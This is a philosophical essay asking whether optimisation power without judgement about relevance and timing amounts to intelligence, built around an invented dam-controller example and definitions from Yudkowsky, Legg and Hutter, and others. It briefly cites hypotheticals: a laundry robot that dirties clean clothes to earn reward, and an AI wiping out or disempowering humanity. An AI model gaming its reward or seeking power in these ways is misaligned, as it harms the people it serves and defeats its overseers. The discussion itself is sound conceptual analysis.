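# Whether optimisation power without judgement about relevance and timing counts as intelligence

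## The question and the three claims inside it

Optimisation is any process that reliably brings about outcomes that rank high on some ordering of outcomes. A thermostat optimises in a small way and a chess program in a larger one. Many artificial intelligence researchers equate intelligence with the power to optimise across enough different settings. An older tradition, which runs from Aristotle and Kant to some present-day philosophers and cognitive scientists, holds that intelligence also requires judgement about what matters, when to act and what will follow. On that view, a system could be superb at achieving its targets and still lack part of intelligence. The disagreement has practical importance because companies and governments now let optimising systems make decisions that people used to make.

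In an invented example, a company owns a dam and has a program control its gates. The program's only instruction is to maximise revenue from electricity, which sells for a high price in the early evening and a low one at night. Holding water back may earn more later, unless a storm fills the reservoir and the surplus goes over the spillway without generating power. Fish spawn in the river below the dam, farms draw irrigation water from it, and a village stands on the bank further down. Before any gate moves, the program (or somebody on its behalf) has to decide which of these facts matter, decide when to release water, and predict what the release will lead to, which might include revenue within the hour and a flooded street by midnight.

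The controller is an optimiser. Its objective is the score by which it ranks outcomes, in this case revenue. The smaller the target it can hit in the space of possible outcomes, the greater its optimisation power. An end is something that somebody pursues for its own sake, and a means is something that serves an end. Opening a gate is a means. Revenue is almost always a means too, though it looks like an end if we consider only the controller. The owners want revenue for what it buys. So an objective, which is a score that someone chose for a reason, need not be anybody's end.

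Judgement is the ability to decide a particular case well when no available rule settles it. Suppose the operating manual has rules to save water in a drought and to lower the reservoir before a storm, and a storm warning arrives during a drought. The two rules conflict, so handling the case well takes judgement. A fact or an option is relevant if it bears on what an agent is doing or should be doing. Timing is the choice of when to stop deliberating, when to wait and when to act. The controller could spend another hour refining its forecast, but by then the evening peak would have passed.

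### Judgement within a goal and judgement about goals

If a fish kill brings a fine, the fish matter to revenue, and a good controller will allow for them just as it allows for the price of power. If there is no fine, and nothing else connects the fish to the company's income, a controller that ignores them makes no mistake about its objective. Working out which case holds is judgement within a goal, which means taking the objective as given and deciding which facts bear on it. Judgement about goals means deciding whether revenue is the right thing to maximise in a valley where people live.

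Judgement within a goal can conflict with judgement about what matters. If the company bears no liability for floods, a controller with better judgement within its goal will more reliably leave the village out of its calculation. A local councillor, by contrast, may see at once that the village matters more than revenue but have no idea which river gauge gives warning of a flood.

Some cases do not fit clearly into either category. The engineers who wrote "maximise revenue" surely did not mean "regardless of harm to the village", and an operator who reads the instruction as they meant it is doing more than maximising the written score. It seems best to count this as judgement about goals, since it corrects the objective.

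It is much easier to argue that intelligence needs judgement about how to pursue a goal than that it needs judgement about whether the goal is worth pursuing. Few AI researchers would deny that a controller is a poor optimiser if it cannot tell rain forecasts from football results, but plenty would deny that it must also judge whether revenue is worth having. In an October 2026 essay for the magazine *Aeon*, the philosopher Sasha Mudd linked that denial to David Hume and cited Kant against it. Downes (2026), in a commentary also titled *Why real intelligence is something more than optimisation*, praises Mudd's account of both philosophers but rejects the essay's conclusion.

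### Three claims

People who say that optimisation is not enough may be making any of three claims.

- The conceptual claim: optimisation without judgement does not deserve the name of intelligence.
- The capability claim: an optimiser without judgement must fail outside well-specified tasks.
- The delegation claim: people cannot hand over to optimisers all the choices that an optimiser presupposes.

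The three claims often appear together, and people easily shift from one to another while arguing. But each can be true while the other two are false, as some variations on the reservoir example show.

Suppose the controller has no judgement at all but never fails. It gets through droughts, storms and a collapse in power prices by searching millions of release schedules, and another optimiser picks its objectives to everyone's satisfaction. The capability and delegation claims would then be false, but someone could still refuse to call the controller intelligent because nothing in it understands what a village is. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a researcher at Google, complains in an essay for Long Now about critics who hold that a model cannot be intelligent no matter what it does. His complaint is fair against anyone who presents the conceptual claim as a prediction. It doesn't apply to a critic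 who was discussing only the concept, since that critic made no prediction about what the model would do.

The capability claim could be true on its own. The controller might break down in the first summer that brings both a drought and a storm warning, and one could still say that it was intelligent, in a narrow way, while its task was well specified. The delegation claim could also be false, because the capability claim concerns only optimisers that lack judgement. If optimisation can also produce systems that have judgement, one of those could make the choices that the controller failed to handle.

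The delegation claim is also independent of the other two. Even if the controller never failed and intelligence required only optimisation, the company might still owe the villagers a human decision about how much flood risk they bear. Susienka (2026) defends a claim of this kind in *Bearing the Moral Weight*, arguing that when someone's life or liberty is at stake, respect for human dignity requires a moral agent who owns the decision. On this view, leaving the decision to an AI can be an injustice even if human experts agree that the AI decided rightly.

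Because the claims are independent, different things count for and against each. The conceptual claim depends partly on what speakers mean by "intelligence" and what they want the word for. Usage alone settles little, because definitions vary. *A Collection of Definitions of Intelligence*, by the computer scientists Legg and Hutter (2007), gathers some seventy, and those from AI researchers mostly concern success in reaching goals. But it also includes definitions from Alfred Binet, a founder of intelligence testing, who took judgement to be the fundamental faculty, and the psychologist James Drever, who located the lowest form of intelligence in an animal's awareness of "the relevance of his behaviour to an objective". The inventor Ray Kurzweil brings in timing by counting time among the limited resources that intelligence uses to achieve goals.

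Legg and Hutter concede that it is difficult to argue that any one definition is objectively correct. They built their own from features that recur across the list, defining intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. They did not include judgement, but they argue that learning and understanding are implicit in the definition because an agent needs them to succeed in so many environments. The same reasoning could cover judgement. If the capability claim is true, an optimiser without judgement will also score poorly on their definition, and the conceptual dispute becomes much smaller.

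One can test the capability claim by watching what systems and people do when nobody has specified the task well. The "must" makes it a bold claim, since a single optimiser that lacked judgement and coped anyway would refute it. Such a case is hard to recognise, because if the controller handles the drought and the storm together, a defender can reply that it must have had judgement after all. No result could then count against the claim. A fair test therefore needs some sign of judgement other than success, such as whether the controller detects that two of its rules conflict.

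In the claim about delegation, "cannot" could mean three things. It may mean that handing over every choice is logically impossible, because each optimiser needs an objective, and any further optimiser that supplies it needs one too. It may instead mean that handing over every choice is wrong, which is closer to Susienka's position and is a matter for moral and political argument. Or it may mean, more modestly, that delegation is unwise while the machines still make too many mistakes. Better test results would weaken only this third version. Susienka sets it aside, and says that the reasons for a human decision go beyond bias, inaccuracy and lack of explainability.

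### Why the conceptual claim is not only about a word

Mudd argues in *From Technocentrism to Humanism* that the conceptual claim has social consequences, because machine learning threatens the virtues societies depend on by confusing people about the nature and value of human intelligence. SmarterArticles' *The Output Standard* (2026) recounts a later paper in which Mudd describes how this might happen. Institutions start to judge thinking purely by its products, and once a machine can produce the same essay, a student's effort in writing one seems unnecessary.

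The choice of goals may be overlooked in a similar way. Neely (2026), in *Boards ask how a model performs*, reports Mudd's argument that defining intelligence as optimisation leaves open which goals are worth pursuing. That decision passes unnoticed to whoever controls the objective. At the reservoir, the company's directors would ask how well the controller maximises revenue, and the minutes might never record that anyone chose revenue as the goal.

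These are partly predictions about behaviour, and some experiments bear on them. Colombatto, Birch and Fleming (2025), in *The influence of mental state attributions on trust in large language models*, asked 410 Americans to rate ChatGPT's mental capacities. They also answered forty questions about which of two countries had the larger or smaller population, and could change each answer after seeing advice attributed to ChatGPT. The advice came from earlier participants and was right about 62 per cent of the time, no more often than the people receiving it were. Those who credited ChatGPT with more intelligence switched to its supposed answer more often. The accuracy of the advice participants saw was not detectably related to their ratings or their willingness to switch.

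The study is correlational, so belief in the chatbot's intelligence may not have caused the trust. It does show what people include in intelligence. The "intelligence" score combined ten ratings that rose and fell together, including memory, planning, considering and deciding. Participants who thought the chatbot was good at remembering and planning also tended to think it was good at considering and deciding, which come close to judgement.

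Changing only the label has a weaker and odder effect. *Look! It's a Computer Program! It's an Algorithm! It's AI!* (Langer, Hunsicker and colleagues, 2021) described the same automated manager to different people under different names. Overall, participants trusted it more, and thought it fairer, when it was called an "algorithm" or a "sophisticated statistical model" than when it was called "artificial intelligence". In a companion study with 397 participants, ten names and thirteen tasks, the name made no significant difference to whether people expected the system or a human to do better. The researchers suspect that the explicit comparison with humans may have hidden an effect. Taken at face value, though, the results are evidence against the idea that the word "intelligence" simply makes people trust a machine. Their beliefs about its capacities probably matter more.

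There is less evidence about handing over decisions to AI. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), an overview of risks, discusses what Shaw and Nave call cognitive surrender, in which a person adopts an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny and lets it override their own judgement. Shaw and Nave did not test whether humanlike descriptions of the AI cause this.

People seem to fear something more specific than intelligence in AI. *Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI* (Pauketat, Shank and colleagues, 2025) reports four experiments in which 2,702 participants read about an AI that was autonomous, sentient, both or neither. Autonomy, defined as the capacity to self-govern, raised the perceived threat of AI more than sentience did. The experiments did not vary intelligence. But self-government is close to choosing one's own goals, so people who hear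 "intelligent" and picture a machine with its own goals may fear it more than people who picture a very good optimiser.

### The case for dropping the word

The word "intelligence" has also been used to justify patriarchy, colonial rule and scientific racism. Cave's *The Problem with Intelligence* traces this history and argues that it may still affect debates about the risks of AI. One response is to argue about what the word should mean, and another is to ask the question without using it.

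Tim Crane, a philosopher of mind at Central European University, gives the strongest argument that intelligence has no hidden nature for science to find and engineers to copy. In *There Is No Scale of Intelligence*, an interview by Arnold (2026), Crane observes that "intelligent" is an evaluative word, like "moral" and "rational", and that people can think unintelligently and still be thinking. The standard also shifts with the context. Someone who reasons poorly in mathematics may have a sharp insight into other people, and calling that emotional intelligence does not commit anyone to a deep psychological nature behind it. Reserving the word for performance on IQ tests is, for Crane, a stipulation. Crane also concludes that no single scale ranks people, animals and machines, so there is no such thing as superintelligence. Crane's *The Myth of Artificial General Intelligence* goes further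 and denies that intelligence is a psychological category at all.

*Why You Can't Say AI Is—or Is Not—Intelligent* also describes the debate as muddled but draws a different conclusion. It argues that the disputants lack a theory of intelligence and that sharper dictionary definitions will not give them one. Crane would presumably reply that no such theory is possible.

If Crane is right, there is no fact for the conceptual claim to describe. The capability and delegation claims are unaffected, since neither depends on the word "intelligence". One can ask whether the controller will fail when a drought and a storm coincide, and who should decide what happens to the village, without settling whether the controller is intelligent.

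Fears about AI also survive if the people who hold them restate them as claims about what AI could do. Brock (2026), in *The Gorilla Is Not an Argument*, attacks the comparison between humans facing superintelligent machines and gorillas facing humans. Brock wants to know what the machine could accomplish and how those accomplishments would become power over people who oppose it. Somebody might be able to supply those details. Sanders and Casar, two members of the US Congress, have tried something similar in *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a bill they announced in September 2026. It defines superintelligence by what a system can do: match or exceed human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. Someone who accepts the conceptual claim might deny that such a system was intelligent, but the ban would still cover it.

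Even if Crane's premise is true, the word "intelligent" could still matter in practice, since people act on evaluative words such as "rational" and "moral" every day. If "intelligent" is a verdict on thinking, then someone who won't apply it to the controller until it shows judgement is in effect advising people in the valley how far to trust it with the dam. That advice could be good or bad whatever intelligence turns out to be. It might also be clearer to avoid the word and advise them not to leave the gates to this program in a summer when the manual's two rules may conflict.

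## Optimisation power and the case for calling it intelligence

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed a way to measure optimisation power in two 2008 blog posts, *Optimization* and *Measuring Optimization Power*. By almost any standard, far more possible outcomes are bad than good. Most arrangements of a car's atoms are not cars, and hardly any of those that are would be better than the original. If a process keeps producing rare good outcomes, chance is unlikely to explain them, and we can calculate how unlikely from how rare the outcomes are.

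### Measuring power in bits

The calculation has four steps.

1. Put a measure on the possible outcomes, which means a way of saying how large any set of them is. If there are finitely many, counting will do.
2. Collect all the outcomes that rank at least as high, on the optimiser's own ordering, as the one it achieved.
3. Divide the size of that collection by the size of the whole. The result is the chance that a random pick would have done at least as well.
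4. Take the negative logarithm to base 2, which turns the fraction into bits.

Suppose the reservoir controller must keep a gate either open or shut in each of the next ten hours. There are 2^10, or 1,024, possible schedules, and the controller picks the one with the fourth-highest revenue. Four schedules, including this one, do at least as well. They make up 4/1,024, or 1/256, of the total, and −log₂(1/256) is 8, so the controller exerted 8 bits of optimisation power. The best schedule would have scored 10 bits, the 512th best 1 bit and the worst none. Each extra bit halves the share of possible outcomes that are at least as good as the one achieved, so an optimiser with 20 bits can reach an outcome in about the top millionth. *Towards Measures of Optimisation*, a later post on the same subject, gives a smaller example in which the second best of eight outcomes is worth 2 bits.

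The score depends only on the ranking. The fourth-best schedule scores 8 bits whether it earns a few pounds less than the best or half as much. A single result is also weak evidence of skill. An operator who tossed a coin for every hour would score 8 bits or more once in 256 attempts, on average, but would have practically no chance of doing so every day for a month.

Adding facts that don't affect the ranking leaves the score unchanged. If we also record which of three colours the gatehouse is, there are three times as many outcomes and three times as many good ones, so the fraction stays at 1/256. Someone has to decide what matters and which outcomes to count before the score can be calculated. Yudkowsky makes a related point from physics. By the second law of thermodynamics, forcing a switch into the right position pushes some disorder elsewhere, perhaps as a single photon of waste heat.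 This is an improvement only because people care about the switch and not about the photon, and an agent whose preferences made no such distinction could not optimise at all.

### Resources and breadth

Bits alone are a poor measure of intelligence. The economist Robin Hanson asked Yudkowsky how optimisation power differed from wealth and power, which also help people achieve unlikely goals. Readers' comments on *Measuring Optimization Power* give more specific counterexamples. A fool who learns the password to an enormous abandoned bank account can achieve more than Einstein without becoming any cleverer. An AI whose only goal is to stop a coin from landing heads can exert only about one bit of optimisation power, even if it vaporises the coin and uses the whole output of a star to check that the coin is gone.

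One commenter compared two tasks that each require ten million binary digits. In one, no two neighbouring digits may be the same. Only two strings out of 2^10,000,000 qualify, so success is worth 9,999,999 bits. In the other, the digits must make a pleasant song when played as an MP3 file. Many more strings qualify, so the song is worth fewer bits, though it seems to take far more intelligence. Yudkowsky replied that the first task looks easy only to someone who can see the short program that solves it, and that anyone trying strings at random would find it harder. That is true, but it means the number of bits doesn't measure how hard a problem is for a mind that can see its structure.

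Yudkowsky defined intelligence as "efficient cross-domain optimization" and never equated it with raw bits. He included the word "efficient" mainly because of natural selection, which built the butterfly. Human engineers still couldn't do that, but natural selection needed billions of years and a planet's worth of organisms, while engineers use very little time and material. *Optimization* therefore suggests measuring a system's power as before and then dividing by the resources it used.

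Hanson objected that dividing by resources makes little sense. An economist would instead write down a production function, which gives a system's output on a task as a function of its inputs and features, and ask how much the output rises as each of them changes. Yudkowsky conceded in his reply, *Economic Definition of Intelligence?* (2008), that the division was "very naive". Suppose one mind achieves 40 bits with a trillion operations and another achieves 80 bits with two trillion. The ratios are equal, but the second mind is probably much better designed, because bits are logarithms. Going from 40 bits to 80 means hitting a target about a trillion times smaller, whereas doubling the number of tries would take a random searcher only from 40 bits to about 41.

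Yudkowsky still doubted that production functions would do better. They work best when inputs and outputs are interchangeable, like barrels of oil, and most products of thought are one of a kind. An economist can use market prices instead, but then hedge funds are doing the valuing, and we can no longer ask how intelligent the whole economy is. Yudkowsky settled for a partial ordering. If two minds have the same resources and one does better, that one is more intelligent. If one has more resources and also does better, we may not be able to rank them. Hanson seems to have been right about the division, and by settling for a partial ordering Yudkowsky gives up the single number that made the proposal attractive. But a partial ordering is enough to rank engineers above natural selection if they would outdo it given the same billions of years, as Yudkowsky is confident they would.

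The other qualification, "cross-domain", is there because real problems aren't confined to one set of rules. A chess player who lifts the opponent's queen off the board is cheating, but outside chess a move like that may be a creative shortcut, and Yudkowsky wanted a definition that counts such shortcuts as intelligent. MIRI's *What is Intelligence?* (2013) adopts efficient cross-domain optimisation as a working definition and suggests making it more precise by measuring an agent's power over a standard range of preferences and environments, with extra weight for those that people care about and a penalty for the resources used.

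### Legg and Hutter's formula

A formula for something similar already existed. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, started from their verbal definition, the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and turned it into mathematics:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) V(π, μ), where the sum runs over every environment μ in the set E.

- π is the agent, which can be any rule that takes the whole history of observations, rewards and actions so far and gives the next action, or a probability for each possible action.
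- μ is an environment, a rule that takes the same history and gives probabilities for the next observation and the next reward. The rewards define the goal.
- E is the set of all environments whose probabilities a computer could calculate and whose rewards never add up to more than 1.
- V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect in that environment.
- K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it.
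- 2^(−K(μ)) is the weight of the environment in the sum. It halves with every extra bit of complexity.
- Υ(π), a capital upsilon, is the agent's universal intelligence.

An environment that takes 10 bits to describe has a weight of 1/1,024, and one that takes 20 bits has about a millionth. The weights reflect Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest hypothesis that fits the evidence. Most people who see 2, 4, 6, 8 expect 10, although a more complicated formula fits the same four numbers and continues with 58. Because simple environments count for more, an agent that bets on simple patterns will do better on average.

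Nobody can calculate Υ exactly, because there is no general method for finding K. An agent's score also depends on which idealised computer one uses to define program length, and Hibbard (2008) shows that the measure is biased unless one restricts that choice.

The formula rewards some kinds of good timing. In one of Legg and Hutter's examples, an agent at the bottom of a playground slide can rest for a small reward or climb for none. If it climbs, it slides down on the next turn and collects more than five times what it would have earned by resting for both turns. An agent that considers only the next reward stays at the bottom, apart from occasional random moves, and scores lower than one that looks two steps ahead.

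Legg and Hutter deliberately left limits on time and computation out of their definition of intelligence, calling them "either superfluous, or wrong". They argue that if such limits are unavoidable, a definition need not mention them. If they are avoidable, and somebody invents a vastly more powerful kind of computer, it would be odd to deny that the resulting machines were intelligent just because they used so much computation. Nor would anyone call a rat with human abilities more intelligent than a human because its brain was smaller. They do see efficiency as a goal for engineers, and their measure favours agents that learn quickly from little data.

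Many of their colleagues seem to disagree. Chen (2026), in *On the universal definition of intelligence*, cites a survey by Monett and Lewis in which experts rated nine definitions. Pei Wang's was the most popular, with 56 per cent in favour. It describes intelligence as adapting to an environment "with insufficient knowledge and resources".

The word "superfluous" is also a problem. Slow thinking does harm in a real environment even if no definition mentions it, because the storm arrives whether or not the controller has finished its forecast. But in Legg and Hutter's framework the agent and the environment take turns, so the storm would not advance while the controller was computing. A controller that needed a century to choose each move would score as well as one that made the same choices in a second. So the formula covers when to wait and when to act, but not when to stop deliberating.

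### The case for calling it intelligence

These definitions are much less tied to human beings than the usual tests are. Yudkowsky imagines the Wright brothers trying to build an aeroplane using a "Fly-Q" test based on the abilities of the average pigeon. An IQ test would be similarly unhelpful to someone designing a machine unlike us. Legg and Hutter make no assumptions about an agent's senses, body or language. MIRI quotes the engineer James Albus, who wanted a definition that covered everything from a thermostat to Einstein.

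Knowing a system's optimisation power also helps to predict outcomes. Someone who plays against Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, will find it very hard to guess its moves but easy to guess that it will win. Usually, predicting an outcome requires working out the steps that lead to it, such as all the collisions that determine where the balls on a billiard table end up. Yudkowsky's test for calling something an optimiser is whether facts about what it wants and how powerful it is make the future easier to predict. A coin that always lands heads fails the test, because "it wants to land heads" adds nothing to "it always lands heads".

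People in AI safety probably find the argument from danger most compelling. Yudkowsky points out that if an AI breaks into the internet, builds molecular machinery and wipes out humanity, "you are still dead", even if you said beforehand that it was only mechanical and "not really intelligent". An AI that can barely steer the future can't do much harm or much good, whatever we call it. MIRI adds that people mostly want to know whether an AI will perform well enough to replace workers or improve itself, and that anyone interested in its inner life can use the word "consciousness".

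This last argument is a good reason to care about optimisation power, but a weaker reason to call it intelligence, since Mudd could accept it without giving up the conceptual claim. The argument from prediction supports the label better, because ordinary people use the word "intelligent" in a similar way. They expect an intelligent opponent to win even when they don't know how it will.

Yudkowsky's account of optimisation power deliberately leaves out judgement about goals. *My Naturalistic Awakening* (2008) describes how Yudkowsky had long contrasted human intelligence with natural selection, and then, for a science-fiction story, invented a physical device that forces certain outcomes without any thought. All three squeezed the future into a narrow region of what was possible. Yudkowsky observes that people who talk about "achieving goals" can go on to ask whether some goals are better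 than others and what wisdom it takes to judge between them. Those questions make little sense when asked of the device. An optimiser could be given any ordering of outcomes and would steer towards whatever ranked highest, which is close to the orthogonality thesis.

### Whether power already includes judgement

Judgement within a goal is another matter, and here the defender has a strong reply to the sceptic. It extends Legg and Hutter's point that their definition already covers understanding, because an agent needs understanding to succeed. (If understanding made no measurable difference to performance, they add, it would be of no practical concern.) Applied to judgement, the reasoning would go like this:

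1. We measure an agent's optimisation power by how highly the outcomes it achieves rank on its objective.
2. In most domains, the outcome depends on noticing the few facts that bear on the objective and on acting before it is too late.
3. So an agent that misses what is relevant, or acts at the wrong time, will miss its targets and show less power.
4. Across a wide enough range of domains, every agent will meet cases that none of its rules settle.
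5. So an agent with high power across many domains must handle many such cases well.
6. Handling them well, with the objective taken as given, is judgement within a goal.

So broad optimisation power already includes judgement within a goal. If the reservoir controller does well through droughts, storms and price crashes, and would do just as well running a railway, it must already be able to tell which facts matter to its goal.

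The reply doesn't address the delegation claim. Every premise takes the objective as given, so the reply can't settle whether revenue was the right thing to maximise or who should have decided that. It doesn't refute the capability claim either, because premise 3 more or less states it. The defender agrees that an optimiser without judgement would fail, and concludes that the optimisers worth worrying about will have judgement. The reply does weaken the conceptual claim. If every broadly powerful optimiser has judgement within a goal, a sceptic who refuses to call such a machine intelligent must mean that it lacks judgement about goals, and that is a harder case to make.

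The weakest step in this case is from high average power to handling hard cases well. In Legg and Hutter's sum, the simplest environments carry nearly all the weight. If describing a river valley with farms, fish and a village took a thousand bits, the valley's weight would be at most 2^−1000, and an agent could fail there completely with almost no effect on its score. A defender can answer that nothing could do well in millions of simple environments without a general ability to learn, which would also help it in the valley. That is plausible, but it is a prediction about which kinds of agent are possible and doesn't follow from the formula.

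### Natural selection, Deep Blue and the lookup table

Natural selection has enormous optimisation power, and its range is broad, including eyes, wings and immune systems. But it has nothing that looks like judgement. A useful mutation spreads because its carriers leave more offspring, and nothing works out why it was useful or whether it will still be useful after the next ice age. Relevant traits emerge through trial and error, in which most variants die. One of Yudkowsky's readers objected that natural selection is not entirely blind, because animals that choose their mates have minds and do some of the selecting. The objection is fair for peacocks but hardly applies to bacteria. So power and breadth without efficiency do not guarantee judgement.

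Deep Blue is the opposite case. It searched about 200 million positions a second when it beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. Commentators had been arguing about it since its first match against Kasparov the year before. *The Beauty of Chess is Skin Deep* (Dubuque, 1996) reproduces a summary by the computer scientist Drew McDermott of what prominent thinkers had told the *New York Times*. Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI, said the machine was intelligent, while most of the others concluded that chess must not require intelligence after all. Even Yudkowsky (1999), on a mailing list, called Deep Blue's success brute force that "cannot be compared to cognition".

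McDermott (1997), in *How Intelligent is Deep Blue?*, agreed with critics that the machine was not really intelligent, but rejected their usual reason, that it searched blindly without understanding the position. He replied that any real explanation of intelligence must break it down into steps that are not themselves intelligent, so a truly intelligent computer would look just as blind from the inside. Grandmasters may do something similar, comparing each position with 10,000 that they have studied and calling the result insight because they are unaware of the comparisons. McDermott's own objection was that Deep Blue was too narrow, since it could win a game but could not recognise a chess piece or talk about the game it had just won.

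Legg and Hutter reach the same verdict. Deep Blue would have a very low Υ, lower even than that of a crude program that records which actions have worked and usually repeats the best one. If the rules of chess changed, Deep Blue would be useless until its engineers rebuilt it, whereas Kasparov would still be a formidable player. Deep Blue showed that search and an evaluation method supplied by engineers can replace judgement on a task as well specified as chess, even though human players surely need judgement to assess a position. That is consistent with the capability claim, and it shows why the defender's argument needs breadth.

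The philosopher Ned Block described the hardest case. In the Turing test, a machine passes if human judges who exchange typed messages with it can't tell it from a person. Block imagined a machine that passes by looking up every reply in a table. Nobody could build it, because if a judge could say any of 1,000 things at each turn, the table would need 10^60 entries to cover conversations of twenty turns. But the machine is logically possible, and its replies would be as good as an intelligent person's even though it only looks them up.

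Legg and Hutter admit that one could raise the same objection against their own measure. They answer that they "simply do not care" whether an agent relies on a clever algorithm or an absurdly large table, so long as it solves a huge range of problems. This answer is consistent, but it weakens the defender's argument about judgement. The table has power and breadth, but its entries cover every case, so it never has to settle a new one. Saying that the table has judgement because its replies are good would make the defender's conclusion true by definition.

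Yudkowsky can give a better answer. The table fails the standard of efficiency because it uses more storage than the Earth could hold. *Optimization* also suggests counting the thinking that went into a system beforehand, and someone or something had to choose all the table's replies. Any judgement the replies show was exercised when the table was filled. The defender could therefore repair the argument by adding efficiency to premise 5. An agent that does well across many domains with limited resources can't try everything, as natural selection does, or store everything, as the table does. It has to ignore most of what is in front of it and still get the important things right. That looks a lot like judgement within a goal, though Legg and Hutter can't use this repair unless they give up their view that limits on resources have no place in the definition.

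### Prediction as the whole of intelligence

Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a Google researcher, suggests that prediction may be the whole of intelligence. The success of language models makes this idea attractive. Engineers first train them only to predict the next piece of a text, yet the models can translate, do arithmetic and write programs. Perhaps this is unsurprising, since the only reliable way to predict the end of a correct calculation is to do the calculation.

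Predicting may be less different from optimising than it looks. Legg and Hutter prefer tests in which an agent has to act, because success in the real world requires it to be "more than an insightful spectator". But if a program predicts what an expert operator would do next at the dam, and someone connects its predictions to the gates, it is running the dam. It would then have whatever judgement it needs to predict the expert's decisions, perhaps including some of the expert's concern for the village.

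Chen's January 2026 paper compares prediction with five other ways of defining intelligence: IQ scores, solving complex problems, maximising reward, adapting to environments and learning efficiently. The comparison uses criteria from the philosopher Rudolf Carnap, who held that a good definition should be close to what people already mean by the word, exact, useful to science and simple.

Defining intelligence as maximising reward is simple but fits the ordinary meaning of the word badly. Chen imagines a laundry robot that earns reward for washing dirty clothes and so starts to dirty clean ones. Most people wouldn't call that intelligent. Yudkowsky could reply that the robot pursues its objective very well and that whoever wrote the objective is at fault. Chen's example therefore counts against the definition only if intelligence includes some judgement about goals.

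Chen also argues that rewards can't separate foresight from luck. A child who turns down one marshmallow now and gets two later may have planned it, or may have wanted the first one and chosen wrongly. This is true of a single trial, as an example from Legg and Hutter shows. A man lays out twenty $10 notes and asks "Yes or No?" about each, handing over the note whenever the answer is yes. Any intelligent player will be saying yes by the thirteenth note, but the man will shoot anyone who says yes to that note. A less intelligent player who hasn't noticed the pattern might say no and survive. Legg and Hutter therefore score an agent by its expected reward over many environments, where such luck should mostly cancel out.

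Chen places Legg and Hutter among those who define intelligence as adaptation. Chen's main complaint about this definition is that it covers too much. Tardigrades survive freezing and some viruses infect several species, but few people would call either intelligent. This complaint seems unfair to Legg and Hutter's formula, since a tardigrade would do badly in any environment where it had to learn a new rule. Chen also objects that nobody can test an agent in every environment, and Legg and Hutter accept this.

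Chen ends up favouring prediction, but not on its own, because a definition based only on prediction doesn't explain how predictions lead to action or benefit. A controller might predict the midnight flood perfectly without adjusting the gates. Chen therefore defines intelligence as the ability to predict accurately and to benefit from the predictions. But what counts as a benefit depends on the objective, and a controller that maximises revenue doesn't benefit from predicting a flood that costs the company nothing.

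## What must be chosen before anything can be optimised

Before the reservoir controller can look for the best schedule, somebody or something has to settle five matters that the search takes as given.

- A description of outcomes, which determines what makes one outcome different from another. The controller's description might include revenue and water level but leave out the fish.
- A ranking of those outcomes. In reinforcement learning, where a program learns by collecting rewards, the user has to define the reward, as *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, points out.
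- The available actions. The controller can open or shut a gate each hour, but it can't open one halfway or telephone the village.
- A horizon, meaning how far ahead outcomes count. If the horizon ends at ten in the evening, a flood at midnight costs nothing.
- Prior expectations, such as how likely a storm is before any data come in.

Some problems make one of the five items trivial. For example, a controller that already knew what every schedule would earn would need no other expectations. But changing any of the five can change which schedule is best, or how impressive it is to find it.

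In the ten-hour example, the controller picked the fourth best of 1,024 schedules, which is 8 bits of optimisation power. An engineer might decide that the exact hours don't matter, sort the schedules into 16 kinds and give each kind equal weight. If the best four schedules form one kind, the controller has hit the best of 16 equally weighted outcomes and scores only 4 bits, although the gates moved exactly as before. Weighting each kind by the number of schedules in it would have kept the score at 8 bits. The score also changes if the 1,024 separate schedules are ranked by the safety of the village. If the same schedule comes 512th in that ranking, half of all schedules do at least as well, and the controller scores 1 bit.

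The same freedom lets people call almost anything optimal. *Optimization's Neglected Normative Commitments* (2023) observes that any decision is the solution to some optimisation problem if one restricts the options enough and frames the objective the right way. A manager who has already promised a customer power at seven could exclude every schedule that keeps the gate shut at that time, run the program and truthfully announce that the computer had found the optimum, but that wouldn't justify the promise.

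### No free lunch

Prior expectations may seem the easiest of the five to do without, since a clever enough search might succeed on any problem. Wolpert and Macready (1997), in *No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, proved that no search can do better than the others on all problems taken together. In their framework there is a finite set of options, and a problem f assigns each option one of finitely many scores. A search algorithm a looks at the options it has tried and their scores, then picks an untried one. Let Φ be any measure of success that depends on the scores found after m tries. Then

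Σ E(Φ | f, m, a), summed over every possible problem f, is the same for every algorithm a.

For example, if there are three gate settings and each earns either 0 or 1, there are eight possible problems. The controller tries the first setting and earns 1, which fits four of the eight. Each of the other two settings earns 1 in two of those four, so there is no reason to try one before the other. When all problems are equally likely, the scores already seen carry no information about the rest. A program that moves towards higher revenue will therefore find high revenue no faster, on average, than one that moves towards lower revenue.

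The obvious objection is that real problems are not drawn uniformly from all possible problems. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) calls the assumption of a uniform draw misguided and says it seems absurd in any real situation. Igel and Toussaint, in *Recent Results on No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, show that all algorithms tie on a finite set of problems if and only if every problem in the set is equally likely and shuffling the scores among the options always produces another problem in the set. Practical problems are unlikely to meet this condition. Releasing slightly more water usually changes revenue only slightly, and shuffling the revenue figures would destroy that pattern.

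Wolpert and Macready agree that in practice nobody faces a mixture in which every problem is equally likely, but they argue that structure in the world doesn't help unless the algorithm fits it. They calculate an algorithm's chance of getting a given result by multiplying each problem's probability by the algorithm's chance of getting that result on it, then adding the products. To do well overall, an algorithm must therefore do well on the problems that are likely to arise. Knowing only that some problems are likelier than others isn't enough to choose an algorithm, because all algorithms perform equally well when averaged over every way the probabilities could differ.

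An algorithm may need to assume only that simple patterns are more common than complicated ones. Everitt, Lattimore and Hutter (2016), in *Free Lunch for Optimisation under the Universal Distribution*, note that a uniform distribution puts most of its weight on problems that are almost random. They instead give simpler problems more weight, much as Legg and Hutter's formula does with environments. Some algorithms then beat others, but under weak assumptions no algorithm that a computer could run does much better than random search. *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning* (2011) had already shown that a similar preference for simplicity gives some algorithms an advantage in classification.

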